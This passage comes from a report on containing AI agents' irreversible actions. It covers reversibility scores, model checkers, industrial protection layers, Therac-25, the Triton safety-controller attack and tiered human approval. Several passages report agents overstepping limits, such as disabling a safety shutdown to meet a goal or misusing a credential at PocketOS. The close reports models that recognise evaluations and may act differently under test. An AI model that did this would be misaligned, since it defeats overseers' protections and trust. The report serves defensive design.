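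Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their five classes and compared the results with the classes in their registry. The classes differed for 118 tools. If an agent needed permission to use any tool in R2 or above, 20 tools would have required permission under the registry but not under the labels, and 41 under the labels but not under the registry. Ten tools classed as read-only based on their labels were in the registry's irreversible class.

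The registry may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI suggestions, 67 came out more severe than the registry's and only six less severe. This wasn't an independent check, but one would expect people to rate tools they know well too leniently, since they tend to picture the normal case. Someone other than the tool's owner should set the score. An unknown tool should start in the worst class and move to a less severe one only on evidence, such as a successful restore.

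### How well models predict consequences

Websites have too many possible actions to score by hand, so researchers have tried having a model judge each action just before it runs. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of this approach. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low risk (minor and reversible, such as adding an item to a cart) or high risk (significant or irreversible, such as deleting an account).

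Without special training, the best model of the time averaged 57.5% accuracy, and frontier models caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Models that reasoned at length were more accurate overall but tended to miss more of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%, though it still missed 24% of them. Many errors came from judging an action by how the page looked, such as flagging a "Checkout" button as high risk when it only led to another page.

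Newer models judge single actions better, but they are still unreliable when the hazard is in the environment. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) asked models to judge 324 actions on a computer desktop. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 79.9% right overall, but 50% on the 58 actions drawn from tasks with a hazard planted in the environment. One such task asks the agent to clear YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history worth keeping.

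The same model then checked another agent's actions during 45 tasks of this kind. The agent finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely without the check and 15 (33.3%) with it. The check turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been going well.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge any of these checkers. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible, so a checker that called everything reversible would be right 99.2% of the time and miss every irreversible call. *SafePred* (2026), a system that predicts an action's consequences before judging it, reached 90.6% accuracy on labelled steps, compared with 89.5% for the best checker that made no predictions, but these figures don't show how many dangerous actions either one missed.

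In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models recorded tasks and asked them whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Models with good overall accuracy often missed many risks, and several models missed far more when the question covered later actions.

Zhao and colleagues also used predictions to block actions in live tests of four models. In office tasks, the safety score rose by 3 to 10 points for all four, but task completion fell for three of them and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) rose about sixfold. In household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose for only one model. The researchers also reversed every prediction for one model in the office tasks, so that the checker allowed actions predicted to be dangerous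 and blocked those predicted to be safe. The safety score rose to 90.1 out of 100, while task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

For now, a model's prediction is good enough to raise an action's score but not to lower it. If the model wrongly raises a score, somebody has to answer an unnecessary question, but if it wrongly lowers one, the action runs unchecked.

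### Where the score breaks

Like Anthropic's count, scoring each tool call separately misses harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose a change of pump rate has a 0.8 chance of being noticed in time and a 0.9 chance of being corrected, so R is 0.28. If the agent has just silenced the monitor, the chance of noticing might drop to 0.2, raising R to 0.82. The score has to be recalculated from the current state of the ward, including the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

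Software can do some of this scoring. Waghmare and Sufi's tool treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list. In replays of recorded runs, this rule would have held for approval all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have held 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web request as a way for data to leak out. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the session rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. *DreamGuard* (2026) is more general and adds up weak signs of risk from step to step. On one benchmark of gradually developing hazards, it stepped in before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of cases.

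Actions that look identical on screen can have different scores depending on context. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it. In their tests, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a richer editor was lost in all three. On a hospital ward, the fact that matters may be in a message the agent read ten minutes ago. *SEAM*, a November 2026 test of agents that operate programs through the screen, asked agents about to confirm a harmful action whether they should stop. They answered that they should in 29–45% of tasks when the warning fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. The software that computes the score should therefore fetch such facts again itself rather than rely on the agent to remember them.

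Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a pump supporting a patient's blood pressure will run dry in four minutes, and the clinician who must approve the switch to a new syringe usually takes ten to reply, the switch might have an R of 0.3, but waiting has an R close to 1. A system that scores only actions will delay the switch and record the delay as a risk prevented. Relative reachability has the same problem because it compares each action with doing nothing, so it never penalizes doing nothing. The remedy is to score the delay as well, and to decide beforehand what the system does if nobody answers. Asking for approval also has drawbacks when nothing is urgent.

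### Making an action easier to undo

A designer can often improve a poor score by changing the action. With soft deletion, the system hides a record and erases it only after a set period, as Railway now does for volumes deleted through its API. If soft deletion raised the chance of a successful restore from 0.90 to 0.99, the R of the database deletion would fall from 0.145 to about 0.06. The period has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. A 48-hour period that starts on a Friday evening ends on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the delay has to come before it, for example by holding the message in an outbox for ten minutes.

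Staging separates preparing a change from making it. The agent writes a draft order or works on a copy, and nothing real happens until somebody commits the result. The agent can do most of its work freely, and the commit is the step to check because all of the risk is there. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that first runs each proposed command on a simulated copy of the network to see whether it would cut off something essential. On its own, the agent may take only reversible steps, such as ending a login session, and it must write a reversal script for every step it proposes. Because the agent writes the script itself, it would be wise to run that on the copy too.

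Small increments limit how much harm accumulates before anyone notices. If an agent wrongly raises a pump's rate from 8 to 40 millilitres an hour and a nurse spots it after 15 minutes, the patient has received 8 millilitres too much. If the agent can raise the rate by only 4 millilitres an hour at a time, with a check every 15 minutes, the excess at the first check is 1 millilitre. This works only if the check includes examining the patient, and it is no use for a drug needed at full rate immediately.

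Where none of this is possible, the system can save the old state before it acts. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that a snapshot can't reverse effects outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi add that the software should confirm the snapshot exists before the action runs, and treat the action as irreversible if there is no snapshot.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases that had them. Similarly, an agent that restores the pump's old rate may overwrite a new one set by a doctor. Before restoring anything, the software should check that nobody has changed it since the agent did. A check like this preserved the colleague's edits in all eight cases, because the software left the file alone for a person to sort out.

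Restoring the agent's own memory to an earlier point can be just as risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which agents repeated actions, including a payment, after being restored from a checkpoint. There is little evidence on recovery in general. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 offered any kind of rollback and that none reported how often recovery succeeded.

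*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery from a common network fault in which a change takes effect but the confirmation is lost, so the agent can't tell whether anything happened. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do. Agents that just tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials, which in a hospital could mean giving a patient a second dose.

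Larger models showed a similar gap. The most effective remedy was to give each request a unique key, so that the receiving service could recognize a repeat and ignore it. These keys raised recovery on a subscription renewal from 40% to 100%, but only 3 of the 12 services in the main test supported them. With the others, an agent that gets no reply should read the device's current state before it tries again, and call a person if it can't read that state.

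## Limits that hold whatever the agent does

Some actions stay irreversible however carefully a designer stages them, and a person can approve the wrong one. These actions need a safeguard that blocks harmful commands even when both the agent and the approver are wrong. Refineries and chemical plants faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because the computers that run their reactors can also overheat them.

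### How a plant separates control from protection

In a simple example, a tank will burst somewhere above 10 bar of pressure, and a control loop normally holds it at 6 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with the target, and a valve opens or closes slightly to correct the difference. If the pressure climbs to 8 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator has a few minutes to act. At 9 bar, a safety instrumented system with its own sensor, logic and valve automatically shuts off the feed. At 10 bar, the pressure overcomes a spring and opens a relief valve, which contains no software.

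The control loop and the safety instrumented system are built from similar parts but used differently. Course slides from Purdue University describe the safety system as the "last line of defense" and show it with a separate pressure sensor. Operators give the control system new targets all day, and engineers retune it. The safety system is far easier to test because it performs one action in response to one condition, which may not occur for years.

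An agent belongs on the control side, where its flexibility is useful for choosing among many acceptable pressures and the other layers are still in place if it chooses badly. It should be able to read the safety system, since it helps to know that the feed will shut off at 9 bar. But it should have no write access, so that it cannot change the shutdown pressure, bypass the system for an hour or reprogram it. On the ward, the agent could request a new infusion rate, but its account could not change the pump's maximum or the monitor's alarm limits.

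### What makes a layer independent

Engineers count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, regardless of what started the trouble and whether the other safeguards worked. Primatech, a safety consultancy, also lists a formal process for reviewing and approving changes to the safeguard. Companies may add criteria, such as that the safeguard was designed for this purpose.

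Safeguards often share a dependency that nobody considered. If the control loop and the safety system read the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at 6 bar, neither will react as the tank fills. The PocketOS backups had this fault because they were stored with the data they protected. Similarly, a second AI model that reviews the agent's commands is likely to make the same mistake as the agent if both are copies of the same model and read the same misleading record.

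The agent's permissions also need checking, because a safeguard whose settings the agent can change works only as long as the agent leaves them alone.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Plants use layer of protection analysis to decide whether they have enough independent layers against a particular accident. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) describes it as a simplified risk assessment that also shows how much more protection a plant needs. The analyst estimates how often the initial problem occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

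Suppose that once a year the agent gives a command that would burst the tank. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails five times in a thousand:

1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year

That is one accident every 2,000 years. Adding a relief valve would reduce this to one every 200,000 years, assuming the valve's failure probability is 0.01, the figure that a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses for rough calculations. But the published figures in that table range from 0.1 to 0.00001, and a relief valve protects only against excess pressure.

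Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. An agent that can also change the safety system can break that independence without being malicious. For example, an agent told to raise production may find that the feed keeps shutting off and treat the shutdown setting as the fault to fix, much as the PocketOS agent treated a credential error. The dangerous command and the disabled protection then have the same cause, so they tend to occur together.

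| How often the agent has disabled protection when it gives the dangerous command | Chance that the safety system fails | Accidents a year | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Safety system, 1% of the time | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 670 years |
| Safety system, 10% of the time | 0.1045 | 0.0105 | 96 years |
| Safety system, every time | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Safety system and alarm, every time | 1 | 1 | 1 year |

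The second row is the most worrying because an agent that disables the safety system in only 1% of the cases that matter triples the accident rate. A better safety system would hardly help, since even a perfect one would lower the rate only to 0.001, twice what it was before the agent had access.

The starting figure of one dangerous command a year may also be too low. An agent that sends 100 commands a day and gets one in 1,000 dangerously wrong will produce about 36 dangerous commands a year, which by the same arithmetic means one accident every 55 years. At that rate the plant is using its emergency protection for everyday control, and the agent or its permissions need to be fixed.

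### Integrity levels and proof tests

Industry grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, and SIL 3 between 0.001 and 0.0001. The tank's safety system, at 0.005, is therefore SIL 2. Bridges and Dowell (2017), in *A Streamlined Approach for Full Compliance with SIL Implementation Standards*, argue that many companies put far too much redundant effort into working out which level they need and then verifying it.

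A level achieved on installation day doesn't last without testing. A control valve that sticks causes trouble at once, but a shutdown valve can be stuck for years before anyone needs it to close. Plants look for hidden faults with a proof test, in which a technician simulates the dangerous pressure and checks that the valve really shuts. If a fault can occur at any time between tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so as an approximation:

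probability of failure on demand = hidden faults a year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a safety system develops 0.01 hidden faults a year and is tested every year, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.005. Testing the same equipment every four years instead raises that probability to 0.02, which drops the system to SIL 1 and quadruples the accident rate.

The limits on an agent need to be tested in the same way. A hospital could use the agent's own credentials to request a rate above the maximum on a pump that is not connected to a patient, and then to try to raise the maximum. Both requests should fail. Repeating the test after every software update would be sensible, because an update can widen an account's permissions without anyone noticing. A similar test on a spare volume would have shown Crane what the PocketOS token could do.

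### The Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then weakened and spread the X-rays produced. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient.

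The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL relied more on software in its successor, the Therac-25, and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without justifying the number. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses.

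In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for proceed, which was standard procedure after such a pause. The machine kept stopping and the operator kept trying until the fifth pause, after which the machine would not continue. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, where a normal treatment is about 200. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the overdose.

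AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. A Canadian regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to force a complete reset, so that nobody could continue by pressing a single key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

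The accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are the best understood. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a correction made in that time could move the turntable without changing the beam settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong with him until he pounded on the door. He died five months later. On 11 April the same sequence injured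 a second man, who died within three weeks.

The operator's decision was understandable. A therapist at another clinic told investigators of days with around 40 dose-rate malfunctions, almost all harmless. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine also wrongly showed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed its radiation sensors. A person who approves an action based on readings from the equipment that has failed is not an independent layer of protection, however conscientious they are.

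The Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled comparison. Leveson and Turner report that it had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, students who edited the settings in odd ways kept blowing fuses, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist there traced the blown fuses to the fault. The fault had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on.

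The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that it could not rely on software alone to make the Therac-25 safe. Leveson and Turner describe the changes that followed, including a hardware check on the turntable's position and a circuit that cuts the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. Both can work even if the software still has undiscovered errors.

AECL's numbers are also a reason for caution about the tank calculation. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review written 30 years after the accidents, says that every software-related accident Leveson had studied came after a probabilistic assessment used to argue that it couldn't happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases its decisions only on verifiable evidence. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began, and none certified under it in the 54 years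 after. The programme also made many other changes, so its record doesn't show that using probabilities does harm. Still, "one in 2,000 years" shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because the tank calculation is much better at exposing a shared weakness than at predicting an accident rate.

### The safety controllers at a Saudi plant

Most safety instrumented systems are computers too, and engineers sometimes have to reprogram them. At Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, the Schneider Electric safety controllers had a switch on the front that turned with a physical key. An engineer's workstation could reprogram a controller when the switch was set to "program", as Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reported, but not when it was set to "run". Chemical Facility Security News (2017) says that designers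 added keys like this mainly to prevent human error, since few people then worried about hackers.

In 2017 intruders reached such a workstation through the company's networks and installed malicious software on the controllers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) cites a finding by the security firm Dragos that the key switch had been in the program position. If the switch had been set to "run", the intruders could not have changed the controllers' logic at will.

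The plant shut down automatically in June and again on the evening of 4 August. According to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, engineers in the control room that evening saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The controllers detected that their redundant processors no longer held matching code and went into a safe state, the condition a device should enter when something essential is missing or wrong. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malicious software, so the plant was protected partly by good design and partly by the attackers' mistakes. A US indictment, described in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that an employee of a Russian defence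 ministry institute took part in the attack.

The safety system was also less separate from the control system than it should have been. Mostia (2018) points out in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks* that the two shared engineering terminals. Their failures were therefore not independent, so the multiplication used in the tank calculation would not be valid here.

According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, somebody had left six controllers in the program position. Its host guesses that this was out of laziness, because turning a key meant a ten-minute trip from the control room and another ten minutes back. The guess is plausible. A hard limit takes effort to get past each time people have a proper reason to do so, and if it takes enough effort, they will leave the limit off.

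The FBI recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode, and that somebody regularly audit the keys. It also recommends isolating the safety network and taking data from it through a one-way gateway that only lets data out. This would suit an agent well, since it could monitor the safety system without being able to send it anything. An agent with an engineer's account can reach the same workstation as an intruder through ordinary access, so the key has to stop the agent too.

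### A learning system with real control

An agent can be given control of equipment without being given access to the systems that protect it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a machine-learning system that Google let run the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only made recommendations, but the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

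Every five minutes, the AI controlling the data centre's cooling read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest use that met its safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The chosen action then had to fall within limits set by the data centre's operators. The local control system at the data centre also checked the action against its own limits before changing anything. If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, which switched the cooling to conventional rules.

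Average savings on cooling energy rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some savings for safety by confining the system to a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind described live trials of a related system, run with the equipment maker Trane Technologies at two other facilities. The system saved about 9% at one and 13% at the other.

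Cooling is a relatively safe place to start because temperatures in a large building change slowly, most bad settings waste electricity rather than hurt anyone, and ordinary automation is ready to take over. Google's system also chose among numerical settings and read no emails or instructions, so nobody could manipulate it with text. A language model can make a much wider range of mistakes, but similar limits can be placed around it, as the Berkeley beamline's device controllers show.

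### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary advice on this subject, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things. The definition the advice adopts extends beyond factories to include building management, fire control and door access systems.

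The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, level 1 local controllers, level 2 the systems that supervise one process, and level 3 those that supervise a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This description does not forbid other arrangements.

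The wording on safety is much stronger. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved a lot in the year since, and this argument will weaken if they keep improving, but the argument from independence will not. A more reliable agent lowers the first number in the tank calculation, but the plant still depends on the other numbers being accurate.

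CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delays that AI can introduce. Because the advice is to limit such control, not ban it, it could still allow something like Google's cooling system. The agencies don't treat human involvement as sufficient, and warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They want operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to push data out to the AI so that it needs no standing access to the plant's network.

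One recommendation that would be easy to adopt on the ward is that logs should identify the AI separately from any ordinary user or machine. An agent that uses the charge nurse's token does not meet this requirement.

### What hard limits cost

Chemical Facility Security News describes safety instrumented systems, a form of physical protection, as custom designs that are costly to install and awkward to maintain. It says that plants typically don't use them when the worst accident would stay inside the facility. An organization with hundreds of agent tools can't build a separate system for each. It makes sense to reserve hard limits for actions that score badly on reversibility and could do serious harm, and to leave the rest to approvals.

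Limits also stop proper actions. A false alarm from one faulty sensor can shut down a plant for days. Many plants therefore install three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 2% chance of a false alarm, this rule cuts the chance of a miss to about 0.03% and the chance of a false alarm to about 0.12%. These figures again assume that the sensors fail independently, but three sensors from one bad batch may all fail together.

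A harder problem is that people can only set limits against hazards they have thought of. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from gaps in the requirements, such as a condition nobody considered, and not from coding errors like the Therac-25's. If an engineer limits the flow of each of two chemicals but doesn't foresee their mixing, an agent can still send both to the same tank. Hard limits reduce the damage from known hazards, but people still have to watch for the others.

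Leveson suggests making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to leave one, which eases some of these drawbacks. The agent at the tank could be allowed to close the feed valve at any time, but need approval to open it and have no way to raise the shutdown pressure. Closing the valve by mistake would lose some production. The rule works only where stopping is safe. A refinery can shut down, but some medical infusions must not stop, so their limits need to include a minimum rate as well as a maximum.

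## Assigning actions to levels of authorization

Most actions will have no hard limit of their own, so the next step is to give each one an authorization level. Five levels cover what an agent on the ward might try:

| Level | What happens to the call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alone | The software runs it and records it | Read a monitor, draft a handover note |
| Runs and notifies | The software runs it and tells a named person at once | Send for a porter, email a supplier |
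| One approver | The call waits until one authorized person approves it | Unlock an internal door, change an ordinary infusion rate |
| Two independent approvers | The call waits until two people approve it, neither seeing the other's answer first | Change the rate of a drug with a narrow safe dose, erase patient records |
| Not available to the agent | The agent has no credentials for it, so nobody can approve it through the agent | Raise a pump's built-in maximum, disable an alarm permanently |

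A notification helps most when it arrives while someone can still act. In the invented scores used earlier, an unlocked ward door had an R of 0.406, mostly because the chance that anyone would notice in time was only 0.60. An alert on the nurse's phone that raised that chance to 0.95 would lower R to 0.06. A log entry that the nurse reads at the end of the shift would leave R at 0.406.

### Which level an action gets

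An action's level of authorization depends on whether someone can undo it in time, how large the loss would be, how many people or systems it affects, and whether waiting does harm. The first three fit in a small grid.

| Harm if the action is wrong | Someone can probably undo it in time | Probably nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Runs alone | Runs and notifies |
| Serious | Runs and notifies | One approver |
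| Death, or serious harm to many people at once | One approver | Two independent approvers |

The grid combines reversibility with the size of the loss because neither is enough alone. A thank-you email, for example, is irreversible, so it would need two signatures if reversibility alone decided the level. The grid places it under "runs and notifies" because the potential loss is small, and notifying a person allows them to stop the next email.

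The "not available" level has a different test. An action belongs there if it would weaken a protection that has to work when the agent is wrong. Raising a pump's maximum would do this, so it is unavailable however carefully two people check the request.

Harm from delay is the hardest of the four to handle. Urgent actions are better handled by getting approval earlier than by moving them to a freer level, because urgency doesn't make a wrong dose any safer. If a pump supporting a patient's blood pressure will need a new syringe overnight, a clinician can approve the switch at the start of the shift, for that patient, that drug and the same rate. The agent can then act at 3 am without waiting, but can't do anything the clinician didn't agree to.

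The authorization level should depend on the specific call and its details, since one tool can do very different things. For example, "set rate" can change a rate from 8 to 8.5 millilitres an hour or from 8 to 40.

### Two published schemes

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends three levels of authorization in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent can take low-risk, reversible actions on its own and medium-risk actions with the operator's knowledge, but it needs explicit human approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS wants developers to write these levels as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. If no reviewer answers within a set time, the request should pass to a second reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default.

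This scheme is a good starting point for a business with ordinary office tools. It requires a person to review every irreversible action, which would be manageable if such actions were as rare as in Anthropic's sample (0.8%), but much less so on a hospital ward. It also has no separate level for actions that need two approvers or for actions the agent can never take. An automated filter partly enforces the second kind of limit by refusing requests that break policy before a reviewer sees them. But the filter can only stop requests it recognizes as bad, so withholding the credentials needed for a forbidden action is more reliable.

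In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions require both agreement among the agents and a human's approval. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a human has to approve. The agencies want a human checkpoint for actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

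Under the same guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, no agent should have access to infusion pumps yet. The approval rules are still useful, because an agent with a low-risk task can take a high-stakes action while doing it, as the one at PocketOS did.

The Australian Government's technical standard for its own departments similarly calls for ways for humans to intervene in irreversible and high-risk actions. It also requires departments to make a human accountable for what their agents decide.

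The six agencies' advice and the five-level scheme differ mainly on moderate-stakes actions, for which the agencies would accept agents as approvers. The evidence on using agents as approvers at this level is mixed.

### When asking pays

Asking for approval has a price, and a short calculation shows when it is worth paying. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the errors saves *p* × *L* × *c* on average. The same reviewer wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good actions, and each of those would have brought a benefit *B*. Asking also costs *k*, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm done by the wait. Asking pays when

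*p* × *L* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *k* > 0

Suppose an action is wrong 2 times in 1,000 and each wrong one costs $50,000. Running it without review then loses $100 on average. If the reviewer never refuses a good action, review saves an average of $13.60 per action when the catch rate *c* is 0.136, and $89 when it is 0.89. Both rates come from the evidence on confirmations in the next section. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $5, so review is worth its cost in both cases, though the net saving is only $8.60 in the first.

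Wrongful refusals can turn the net gain from review into a net loss. If the reviewer turns down 5% of good actions and each was worth $1,000, the refusals cost $49.90 per request. The careful reviewer still yields a net gain of about $34 per request, but the careless one now loses about $41. If the agent can simply resubmit a refused action, *B* is only the cost of the delay, and refusals cost less.

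A second approver can only catch what the first one missed, so adding one saves *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*) × *c* if both are equally good and their errors are independent. With the figures above, that is $11.75 for two careless reviewers and $9.79 for two careful ones. At $5 a review, a second review barely pays for itself on a $50,000 loss, but on a $5 million loss it is worth about $1,000. This is why two approvers are required only in the bottom corner of the grid.

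### Why the sum shouldn't settle deaths

The formula works the same way for a death as for a lost database, once the death is given a dollar value. Suppose a hospital sets that value at $10 million and estimates that one in 10 million unreviewed actions kills someone. The expected loss is $1 per action, so a $5 review fails the test.

But nobody knows *p* that precisely. Even a record of 30,000 actions without a death is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 10,000, which would make the expected loss $1,000 per action. Such a record could therefore justify either skipping the review or requiring it.

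The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The hospital saves a nurse's time while the patient takes the risk, and the patient may not know that anyone made the trade. For both reasons, it is safer to require at least one approver for any action that could kill, and to use the sum only to raise the level above that minimum. Where delay could also kill, the comparison should include only expected deaths with and without the review, not money. The approval can then come in advance, as it does for the syringe.

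### Earning a freer level

An agent that starts under close supervision should be able to earn more freedom, at least for actions that can't kill anyone, but whoever sets its permissions has to decide how much evidence that takes.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

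This is a stricter standard than the rule of succession used earlier for backups. Thirty successful restores give an estimated success rate of 0.97, but they rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The estimate is adequate for ranking actions, but an upper bound on the failure rate is more appropriate for deciding whether to remove a safeguard.

Combined with the rule for asking, the bound gives the number of error-free trials an agent needs before it can stop asking. With a $5 review that catches 89% of errors, asking about a $50,000 action costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1 in 8,900. Showing that the rate is that low takes roughly 27,000 error-free trials, or more than three and a half years for an agent that performs the action 20 times a day. For a $500 action, the threshold is 1 in 89, which takes about 270 trials, or two weeks. Agents can therefore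 qualify to act without supervision quite quickly on low-value actions, but mostly not on high-value ones, because the model will have been replaced long before it completes enough trials.

The trials also have to resemble the real job and be reasonably independent of each other. Zhang and colleagues found that overstepping was concentrated in particular pairings of agent and task, so running the same 30 tasks 1,000 times each gives much weaker evidence than running 30,000 different tasks once each.

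ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this kind of graduated autonomy, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to remove it. Removing access matters as much as widening it. An action should return to its previous level the same day after a single serious failure or a change of model.

### When a clean record misleads

Counting clean trials assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

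A model can suspect it is being evaluated without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audit looked inside the model for signs that such awareness had shaped a substantive choice and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

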